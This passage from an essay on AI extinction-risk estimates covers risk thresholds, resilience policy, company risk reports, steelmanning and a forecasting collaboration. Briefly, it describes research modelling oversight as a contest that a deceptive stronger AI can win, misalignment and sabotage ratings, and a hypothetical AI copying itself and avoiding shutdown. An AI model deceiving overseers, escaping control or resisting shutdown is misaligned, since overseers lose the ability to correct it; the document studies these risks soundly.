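A government that ignores any probability below some cutoff, such as 0.01%, can end up ignoring a much larger risk. For example, a 2% risk can be divided into a thousand scenarios of 0.002% each, all of which fall below the cutoff. The government would have to add up the scenarios before applying the cutoff, and to do that it would need to decide which ones belong together.

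Pascal's wager is a good comparison for someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a billion and still wants to make it the world's top priority, but not for someone who puts it at 3%, since people insure their houses against much less likely events. Taking a 3% risk seriously doesn't require counting future generations either, because even a 1% chance that everyone alive will die amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk would have drastic implications if governments could rely on the figure, and even mention stopping AI development. They object that they see no evidence for the figure, and they would object in the same way to a figure of 30%.

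Cluelessness about long-run effects is a deeper problem, because it affects the tenth in the example as well as the 2%. The philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out in 2016 that even helping someone across the road can change who meets whom, and therefore who is born centuries later. We have no reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so she thinks we can ignore them. Decisions are harder when there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Slowing down AI would give safety researchers more time, but it might also shift development to countries with weaker rules or delay cures for diseases. Someone who can't tell which effect is larger doesn't know whether a slowdown would raise or lower the risk, and a more accurate p(doom) wouldn't help.

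This uncertainty gives governments a reason to prefer measures that they can reverse or whose effects they can observe within a few years. It isn't an argument for leaving AI alone, because the long-run effects of doing that are just as unclear.

### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help across a range of risk estimates is close to robust decision making. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more specific proposal in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call for many kinds of defense against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and say that resilience is the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that still work when a model is misaligned or in the wrong hands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes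 a similar case for measures that don't restrict what companies can release, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

Resilience is attractive because much of it would be useful even without an AI catastrophe. Factories that can quickly produce a new vaccine help against natural pandemics as well as one that someone designed with AI, and secure software keeps out human hackers too. Suppose the 2-unit measure also brings 1.5 units of benefits unrelated to AI catastrophe. It then needs to save only another 0.5 units, so the threshold falls from 2% to 0.5%. If the other benefits are worth at least 2 units, the measure is worthwhile even at zero risk. People who disagree about p(doom) can then support it for different reasons. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Brian Jackson (2026), recommends resilience as a core part of a competitive national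 AI strategy.

But a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Vaccine factories and backup power would help people recover from many disasters, but they might do little against a superintelligent system trying to prevent the recovery. A government that considers only policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible would also reject the full measure in the example, which would gain 10 units if the risk were 12%. Resilience is a good place to start because it requires little agreement. But whether it is enough depends on how large the risk is, which its supporters hoped not to have to settle.

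### Attempts to calculate the risk

Some researchers think better methods could narrow the range. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the non-profit SaferAI, observes that regulatory proposals increasingly require companies to assess risks to society, although no rigorous quantitative method for doing so exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds a similar gap in official standards, most of which were written for narrower AI systems.

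The SaferAI review compares two leading proposals. One is to describe scenarios that end in harm and estimate the risk of each, much as Carlsmith did with his six premises. The other is to set risk thresholds using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects in which each variable has a probability for every combination of its causes. People still have to supply those probabilities, but the diagram can show that several steps depend on the same thing, such as how hard AI is to control. This is easy to overlook when multiplying a list of premises.

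Jackson and colleagues also drew on a workshop with 22 experts, which left many questions open, including how to structure the models, what evidence to use and how to check the results. They conclude that progress will also depend on independent evaluators, companies disclosing more, and institutions that can keep the models up to date.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence before they build it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and a result, this would create political pressure to act on it. His own calculation put the probability at about 90%.

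*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant", after a physicist who is supposed to have estimated the chance that the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere. The paper treats oversight as a contest between an AI system and the weaker systems that supervise it, and uses the probability that the stronger system wins to estimate the Compton constant. However, the experiments used simplified settings, and the models deceived because the researchers instructed them to. A superintelligent system might behave quite differently, so the results of these contests are limited evidence about how likely humans are to lose control.

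Tegmark and his co-authors also warn that the probability for a single system isn't enough, because companies will keep building new ones. If ten systems each have an independent 2% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 18%. A government that checked each system separately against a threshold could allow a much larger total risk than it intended.

### What a company means by "low"

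Companies mostly still describe the risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls various dangers "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic reached this rating partly by multiplying three factors for each kind of misalignment, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The factors are roughly how likely the problem is to exist, how much harm it could do and how likely the company is to fail to stop it. For misalignment Anthropic has already observed, the post lists the levels as high, low and low. If "high" means 80%, the product is 0.8% when "low" means 10% and 3.2% when "low" means 20%. A small difference in how people understand "low" could therefore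 put the risk on either side of a 2% threshold.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. A rating that depends on limited capabilities can become outdated with the next model. The reviewers had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

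The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR had come to similar conclusions about earlier models. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from the model automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish this. In each case the reviewers accepted the company's rating partly or mainly for reasons other than its safeguards or its arguments.

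Even an exact probability would not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that technologists have set the thresholds themselves because legislatures and the public haven't agreed on how much AI risk to tolerate. Technologists' incentives differ from the public's. If a company paid the full 2 units for the measure in the example but counted only 1% of the harm, it would not find the measure worthwhile even if a catastrophe were certain.

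Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works with METR, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge it for themselves. Competing companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, and scientists outside the industry could help write its standards. Those scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have much less to gain from faster development, so Cotra expects them to balance safety and speed differently.

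## Arguing against the strongest opposing case

Even if AI companies published all the evidence that Cotra wants, people would still disagree about what it means. Researchers who steelman a view try to answer the best case for it, but "best" could mean the case its holders would make or the one its critics find hardest to answer, and these often differ.

### Four ways to treat an opponent's view

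The principle of charity is that listeners should choose a reasonable interpretation of what someone says. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson used it to explain how we understand anyone at all, since we couldn't work out what people's words mean without assuming that most of their beliefs are true. In an ordinary argument, a charitable listener might hear "AI will kill us all" as a claim about what is likely, even though the speaker didn't say "probably".

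The philosopher Daniel Dennett's rules for criticism, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, require you to restate your opponent's position so clearly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way themselves. You must then list the points on which you agree and say what you have learned from your opponent before you criticize. Tweet (2016) observes in *Direct Dialog on Religion* that people usually caricature an opponent's view without realizing it, and Dennett's rules give the opponent a chance to point this out.

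A steelman is a version of your opponent's argument that is harder to answer than the original. You can add evidence, replace a bad premise or narrow the conclusion, and your opponent doesn't have to approve the changes.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if judges can't tell it from a person. In Caplan's version, an atheist might pass if Christians who read a set of answers can't tell which ones the atheist wrote. The atheist isn't allowed to improve on Christianity and has to reproduce even the arguments that seem weak. *Ideological Turing Tests*, an index of posts on LessWrong, includes the results of a 2015 test on vegetarianism and a November 2025 attempt at one on effective altruism.

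| Practice | What the speaker has to do | Who can tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Principle of charity | Choose a reasonable reading of the other person's words | The speaker |
| Rapoport's rules | Restate the view, list agreements and lessons, then criticize | The opponent |
| Steelmanning | Answer the strongest version they can find or build | The speaker |
| Ideological Turing test | State the view as one of its holders would | People who hold the view |

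Someone can imitate a view's supporters convincingly and still fail to come up with a strong case for it. A geologist, for example, might pass for a believer in a flat earth without finding any version of that belief hard to answer.

### One disagreement, restated both ways

The dispute over whether p(doom) figures are more exact than the evidence supports shows how far a steelman can drift from the original argument. The table gives three versions of each side's argument, as an opponent might restate it.

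| Version | A safety researcher restates the objection | A critic restates the case for numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Nobody can predict the future, so these probabilities are meaningless. | Experts have measured the risk of extinction, and it is 5%. |
| Steelman | A single figure hides how unsure the forecaster is, so forecasters should give a range and explain where it came from. | People who forecast well on short-term questions have good judgment, so we should trust their estimates of extinction risk too. |
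| As its holders would put it | No past cases, theory or track record supports these estimates, so a government can't use them to justify restricting people. | Anyone making policy on AI already relies on a guess about the risk, so people should state their guesses openly, even though they may be wrong. |

The writer Nathan Robinson made a complaint similar to the weak version of the objection, so that version isn't invented. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) borrows three terms from the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey: a straw man distorts an argument, a weak man is a poor argument that somebody really made, and a hollow man is an argument that nobody made. An article on Econlib repeats Caplan's point that you aren't attacking a straw man if your opponent really is making the argument. It is therefore fair to answer Robinson, but not to treat that answer as a reply to Narayanan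 and Kapoor.

The safety researcher's steelman is a good argument, and close to what Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed in 1990, but it turns an objection about the use of public power into advice on how to write up a forecast. The researcher can easily accept that advice by writing "0.4% to 3%" instead of "2%". That wouldn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to governments relying on such estimates however wide the range is. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is also about whether governments should halt progress or divert public energy to risks that nobody can quantify accurately.

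The critic's steelman fails in a similar way. A critic who respects track records will tend to build the best case for numbers on them, and can then refute it with the near-zero correlations from the 2022 tournament. But Ezra Karger, who helped run that tournament, makes a different argument in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter but hardly ever state that assumption. His team wanted to make such beliefs visible, and he concedes that the experts and the forecasters "might both be wrong". To answer Karger, the critic would have to argue that stating a guess does harm, for example by giving it undeserved authority.

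Neither person in this example was careless or hostile. But each used their own standards to improve the other's argument, and those standards are part of their disagreement.

### Whether steelmanning is worth the trouble

The blogger Ozy Brennan criticized steelmanning in a 2016 post, "Against Steelmanning", using the example of a Marxist and a liberal. As a commenter on the later post *In favor of steelmanning* summarizes the danger, you can miss the most important insight in another person's argument if you put it in the form that seems strongest to you. For instance, a liberal might turn a Marxist's claim about which class owns the factories into a claim about unequal schools, and then find the new claim quite persuasive.

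In a comment on Brennan's post, Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning is useful for someone who has met only a bad version of an idea, but is not a tool for understanding people. He thought that someone who knows quantum mechanics only from the self-help author Deepak Chopra, for example, should try to imagine what a physicist would say before dismissing the theory. In a conversation with someone you respect, he thought you should mostly try to pass their ideological Turing test.

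He allowed two exceptions. You can offer a steelman to reveal your own assumptions, and you can accept someone's conclusion for a reason of your own, as long as they are free to reply that their original reason matters. If a colleague wants to slow down AI because companies can't control it, and you agree because of its effect on jobs, your colleague should reject your reason as a substitute, since a law written to protect jobs might not cover a dangerous system that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

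Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that the steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views", and that he found them very unsatisfying to engage with. He preferred to look for the premises behind a person's most important decisions and address those.

*ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022) collects these remarks and builds a general case on them. Rob Bensinger argues that what a person believes is a factual question, and that improving their belief before answering it makes the facts harder to see. It also makes mistakes harder to notice, because the person who made one never hears about it. He recommends organizing most arguments around learning about the subject, passing each other's ideological Turing tests and finding cruxes, the points that would change someone's mind. He cares only about getting the substance of a view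 right, not about imitating its holders' jargon. He still finds steelmanning useful for brainstorming.

Bensinger is more critical of charity, because people use the word both for being friendly and for describing a view accurately. If someone's position is absurd, a friendly description of it will be inaccurate. People can also protect a bad argument that leads to a ridiculous conclusion by complaining that the critic has read it uncharitably.

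A recent quarrel shows why it helps to judge tone and accuracy separately. Alexander once summed up the ethos of his blog as "charity over absurdity". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) tells the psychologist that his public writing on AI has been "dishonorable", but admits that Pinker's letter to him was reasonable and charitable in style. A reader can't tell from either man's tone whether he understood the other's arguments or described them correctly.

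*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (Davis, 2024) reverses Bensinger's title. Davis usually wants to learn about the world, and other people's beliefs interest him only as a guide to it. He says he couldn't pass for a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think learning to would be worth the effort. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass for him before they speak, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes.

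Davis thinks steelmanning comes naturally to anyone who wants the right answer. When a colleague suggests a flawed change to some code, for example, programmers often fix the flaw and use the suggestion. Similarly, if a critic makes a faulty argument against your theory, repairing the argument might reveal a real weakness that you would miss if you only refuted it.

The comparison with code is imperfect because a programmer can run repaired code to see whether it works, whereas someone who repairs an argument usually has only their own opinion of the result. Davis concedes that people sometimes make an argument worse while believing they have improved it, and recommends the ideological Turing test as a remedy.

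Such failures may be common, because people rarely state all their reasons. Say a colleague has five reasons for thinking AI is dangerous, but leaves out the first because it seems obvious and the last two for lack of time. You improve the two you heard and answer them, but your best version may still be weaker than the complete argument. You won't find out unless you try to explain the whole view and your colleague tells you what is missing. A reader raised a related objection with Davis, asking how anyone could strengthen an idea they didn't understand. Davis replied that understanding comes in degrees, and that people can often see how to fix an argument they could never have written themselves.

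Davis also thinks the community changed its mind about steelmanning for a bad reason. In 2008 the writer Steven Kaas advised people interested in truth to fix their opponents' arguments. By 2017 Yudkowsky was telling people to stop, and pointing out that both he and Karnofsky had publicly opposed the practice. In a later review of his own post, Davis objects to treating two people's authority as a reason in a community that says it values argument. His objection is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had also given reasons.

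Another reviewer of Davis's post sensibly proposed using steelmanning for positions and the ideological Turing test for people. A researcher who wants to know whether their own p(doom) is too high should look for the best argument that it is, whether or not anybody has made it, but one who publishes a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor should answer what those two think. It would also help if writers said which they were doing.

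### Who decides what counts as strong

The person who steelmans an argument decides what its strongest version is, and may not recognize some of its strengths. A critic might say that public attention is limited, and that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and gives them a say in writing the rules. A safety researcher could drop the claim about motives as a personal attack and keep the one about attention. The researcher would then answer the point about attention but not the critic's question of who should write the rules.

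Personal experience can disappear in the same way. A man arrested after a face recognition system misidentified him might complain that the police trusted the software and ignored him. If a researcher restates this as "the error rate is too high", the complaint becomes easier to measure, but it is now about the software instead of the police. Offering to improve his argument may also imply that he couldn't make it himself. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse had a similar worry about tolerance. He thought that in an unequal society, tolerating every view did little more than protect existing arrangements.

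A defender of steelmanning can reply that these are bad steelmen. The strongest version of a claim about power would keep its focus on power and add evidence of which company influenced which rule and what it gained. The defender can add that a company's motives don't show whether the danger is real, so a researcher can reasonably separate the two questions as long as they answer both.

This shows that steelmanning doesn't have to leave out power or experience. But it doesn't help a researcher who sincerely thinks such claims are weak, because nothing in the practice would reveal the mistake. Dennett's first rule would reveal it, since the arrested man could say that his complaint was about the police. Asking people is harder when a group's members disagree, because whoever chooses the judges for an ideological Turing test also chooses whose version of the view counts.

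### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people would agree more about AI risk if they understood each other better. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Some readers had blamed the stalemate in the 2022 tournament on too little discussion or a lack of participants who could make the case for concern well.

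The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 participants were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes.

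The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives the median answers to this and several related questions.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
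| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The discussions contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The skeptics' median rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

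The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to what would happen next. The skeptics expected AI to take much longer to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, and thought it less likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also thought killing everyone would remain difficult and society would respond better to the danger.

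These differences came from the groups' starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected less intelligent species to do badly when a more intelligent one appears.

"Skeptic" is a slightly misleading label for people who gave AI a 30% chance of doing severe harm within a thousand years, where severe harm included a halving of the population or very low well-being. Several of them considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that even a 1% risk was high. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) summarized the project. In a comment on that summary, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the focus on extinction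 confusing. He broadly agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than such outcomes.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics, who wanted real demonstrations instead of theory, would be more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Most of the other leading cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics wanted to know about new lethal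 technologies and power-seeking AI systems.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The summaries match on most points, but there are two important gaps. First, the skeptics were much more likely than the concerned participants to list caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones, among the best arguments for concern. That is how someone who thinks the danger is unlikely would steelman concern, and a person who gives catastrophe a 20% chance doesn't need the argument. Second, the skeptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to be dangerous enough to cause extinction. This claim isn't among the main points in the concerned participants' summaries, even though the groups' dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart.

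The test of understanding was also easier than Caplan's. The researchers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, which invites people to choose the ones they find strongest, and then compared the lists themselves. Under Caplan's test, a skeptic would have had to pass for a worried researcher in front of worried researchers. Some participants said the other group had misunderstood them. But people who had spent dozens of hours on each other's arguments knew them far better than most opponents do, and they still disagreed enormously.

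*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis with a different method. It uses an algorithm to compare the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and finds that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. The method doesn't involve the speakers, so it can't show whether they would accept its account of their views.

### When arguments do change minds

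Scientists who run experiments with their opponents report similarly modest changes. Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). The scholars rarely gave up their theories, but they often understood better when each side was right. One said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". All 13 projects had led to a publication or were close to one, so the sample leaves out collaborations that broke down. These scholars could also run a new experiment to settle a point, which nobody can do for extinction.

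Other people change their views much more easily. The Harvard audience described earlier had a median estimate between 40% and 60% before one event on the case that AI will kill everyone, and 70% after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who answered both surveys. The event included a two-sided conversation, but the audience chose to come, and there was no comparison group. Unlike the institute's 22 participants, the audience members weren't selected for holding firm and opposite opinions. The shift is evidence that an audience can be persuaded in an evening, but it doesn't show that the new estimate was better.

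Research on other subjects suggests that arguments work better when they address a person's own reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which AI models talked with believers in conspiracy theories and presented evidence against the particular claims each person found convincing. Their belief in the theories fell substantially and stayed lower. The paper itself found that the dialogues also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) tries to explain why fact-checks change people's beliefs but hardly affect their attitudes. It proposes that the corrected belief often wasn't important to the attitude.

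If that is right, an ideological Turing test is useful to anyone who wants to persuade, because it shows which beliefs matter to the other person. It may help less with AI risk than with conspiracy theories, which known facts often contradict. The 22 forecasters mostly disagreed about things nobody knows yet.

### Getting past the first objection

People have to know the best opposing case before they can answer it. In an October 2026 blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers divides arguments into layers. The first contains the objections that occur to people as soon as they hear about an issue, the second the usual replies, the third the answers to those replies, and so on. Gowers finds it disheartening when climate change deniers repeat a first-layer argument whose rebuttal anyone can find in seconds. He admits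 that until recently his own arguments against extinction risk were mostly of this kind.

In January 2025, Gowers and Yudkowsky recorded a three-hour conversation that was never released. The recording had sound problems, but Gowers thinks the main reason was that he didn't take the risk from AI very seriously and had little to offer beyond first-layer objections, which didn't interest Yudkowsky. Gowers's main objection was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. A common reply is that a chess program defends its king very effectively whether or not it wants anything. Someone who knows that reply can still object that a chess program pursues its goal only on the board, and that a system trained on many different tasks may never pursue any single goal so persistently.

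Gowers had avoided the subject partly because he was afraid of being convinced. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he didn't know how he could face his young grandson without making a big effort to prevent it. He changed course after agreeing to advise a new institute on the mathematics of AI safety, founded by another Fields medalist, Jacob Tsimerman. He then read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, within 24 hours, and found it better than he had expected from the reviews.

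He still doesn't recommend any particular view of the risk, because he is too uncertain. He asks only that people who dismiss it for first-layer reasons learn the replies and work out how to answer them. The same request applies to people who believe in the danger and have never looked for the best replies to their own arguments. But knowing more layers doesn't make someone right. People who find the first argument for AI risk convincing are more likely to keep reading, so believers will be overrepresented among those who know the later layers best, even if the skeptics' unwritten answers are good.

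## How the norms are taught and rewarded

Many of the replies and counter-replies in arguments about AI risk appear on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the AI Alignment Forum. Writers there often give probabilities and list what would change their minds. Newcomers see respected members do this, and people who do it well get readers, jobs and grants, though no rule requires it.

Some of this is selection rather than teaching, because people who already like putting numbers on things are more likely to stay. One post in *AI alignment fieldbuilding*, an index of forum posts, reports that the share of participants in a 2022 alignment course who worked on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%. But many people take such a course because they already want to work in the field, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the course.

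### Votes and labels

LessWrong readers vote posts up or down, and the site shows high-scoring posts to more people. Votes from users with many points count for more, so established members have the most influence over what newcomers read. Many authors begin with an "epistemic status", a line in which they state how sure they are or how much work they have done. Reinstein, for example, put "Status: early stage" on an announcement of a tool that searches forum posts for cruxes and "what would change my mind" statements. Such labels encourage authors to admit when their evidence is weak, but nobody checks them, and an author can also use one to avoid blame for a poor argument.

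Votes can put pressure on organizations too. In July 2024 a LessWrong post urged the careers charity 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. It received 272 points and 71 comments, while the posts listed around it had between 7 and 61 points. The score shows that many members approved of the post, but not that they were right.

### Bets, rankings and practice

Public bets reward people for saying something definite enough to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only their reputations on the Mathematical Olympiad, but in 2017 Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan bet money on whether misaligned AI would end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it doesn't. If Yudkowsky loses, he will in effect have borrowed the $100 at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation.

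Forecasting platforms reward accuracy with money and rank. *Programming Prescience* (2026), an interview study of 15 people who build forecasting bots, describes a quarterly contest with a public leaderboard and a $50,000 prize pool. The platform gives entrants a template that includes basic principles of human forecasting, so a beginner's bot follows them by default.

A high rank in a forecasting survey can serve as a credential. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* introduces Ajeya Cotra as having come third among more than 400 participants in a 2025 survey of AI forecasts, and 80,000 Hours opens the same interview by praising her "strong track record". Forecasting accuracy is a better reason to listen to someone than fame, but the survey tested forecasts of AI progress over one year, so a high rank in it is little evidence of good judgment about extinction risk.

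People can also practice calibration on their own. In 2018 Open Philanthropy released a free web app that asks factual questions, records how confident users are in their answers and shows them how often they were right. Users do well by admitting what they don't know. The app can give this feedback only because every question has a known answer.

### Jobs, prizes and grants

80,000 Hours teaches its readers to choose a career by asking how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. In Overthink's *Episode 101*, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, describes how the organization used these criteria to recommend work on AI risk, and how its job board has sent people to AI companies and the British government. This rewards readers who will act on rough estimates. Ahmed points out that one of the estimates is out of date, because AI safety has received so much money that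 it is no longer neglected.

Some funders have offered prizes for changing their minds. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probability estimates about AI. It put a 15% chance on humanity losing control of AGI, and most of its own future as a result, if AGI arrived by 2070. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates, but it collapsed with FTX two months later. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest and in 2023 divided $225,000 among six essays, most of which argued that the risk was lower or AGI further off than many in the field believed.

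These contests are good evidence that funders will pay for disagreement, but only about what the probability should be. An entrant could win by showing that 15% should be 3%, but someone who thinks no number is justified would have had trouble even entering. Insiders also usually judge the contests. When a contest on two central alignment problems announced its four judges, a commenter warned that the panel would look very odd to machine learning researchers because, by their quick count, the four had published one first-author paper between them at the top conferences.

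Grant-makers have applied the norm to themselves. Open Philanthropy's staff attach probabilities to what they expect a grant to achieve, which makes them say what success would look like. By March 2022 they had scored 743 of these forecasts. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, but the average Brier score was about 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The Violet Hour describes the underlying norm as a belief that credences are usually accurate enough to help guide action, even on very strange questions. In practice, according to the same essay, people still rely heavily on intuition and informal argument, and those at the large organizations don't take the output of any one model literally.

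### Ahmed's study of an epistemic culture

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied several of these channels together in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday. An epistemic culture is the set of practices through which a group produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing physicists with molecular biologists.

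Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, people worried about existential risk and others with related interests have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) had applied the term to AI researchers in general, using an older definition that requires recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The newer definition used by Ahmed and colleagues leaves open whether the members deserve any authority.

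The research began in 2022 with the people and projects that the Future Fund was paying, and became a qualitative description of four mechanisms:

- online community-building, through career advice and web forums
- AI forecasting
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that each mechanism both draws people in and produces the claims that keep them involved. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted by other forum members. The student eventually realizes that one community has shaped all these choices. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organizations, so Ahmed and colleagues expect its ideas to remain influential whatever critics say.

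They conclude that a small group of similar people gets to produce knowledge in AI safety. Ahmed told Overthink that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from physics and philosophy, and that they read the same few books. They post research without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some forum users advise each other to play down their links to effective altruism, and she called for disclosure like that expected of scientists funded by the tobacco industry. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says policymakers should turn to experts on AI's social effects "equally, if not first".

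The study began with one funder's grantees, an approach that can easily turn up ties to effective altruism while missing safety researchers who have none. Ahmed also found that most of her interviewees were sincere and that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. The way a community recruits doesn't show that its claims are false. In 2024 Ahmed wondered what excuse people who expected AGI within three to five years would give when the time was up. That period hasn't ended, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

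Ahmed's own paper didn't go through ordinary peer review either. The editors of the special issue told Hendrix that its authors had reviewed one another's work in a deliberately supportive process. Earlier reviewers had objected to papers that criticized the computing community or named power as a problem. Safety researchers give a similar reason for leaving academic venues, and in both cases an outsider can't easily tell whether the original reviewers were prejudiced or right.

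Safety researchers have said little about the study. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the three comments were about the length of the paragraphs and the difficulty of finding the main point. But many researchers accept part of the study's criticism. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews, people in the field said their own community's mistakes included too little independent thought.

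### The price of a separate ecosystem

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives a more sympathetic account of how the community came to work apart from universities. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Researchers who cared about it therefore built their own ways to train people, fund projects and publish results.

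Researchers at non-profits gained speed and freedom. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Non-profits can also study risks without a company's permission. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through papers for anything unflattering.

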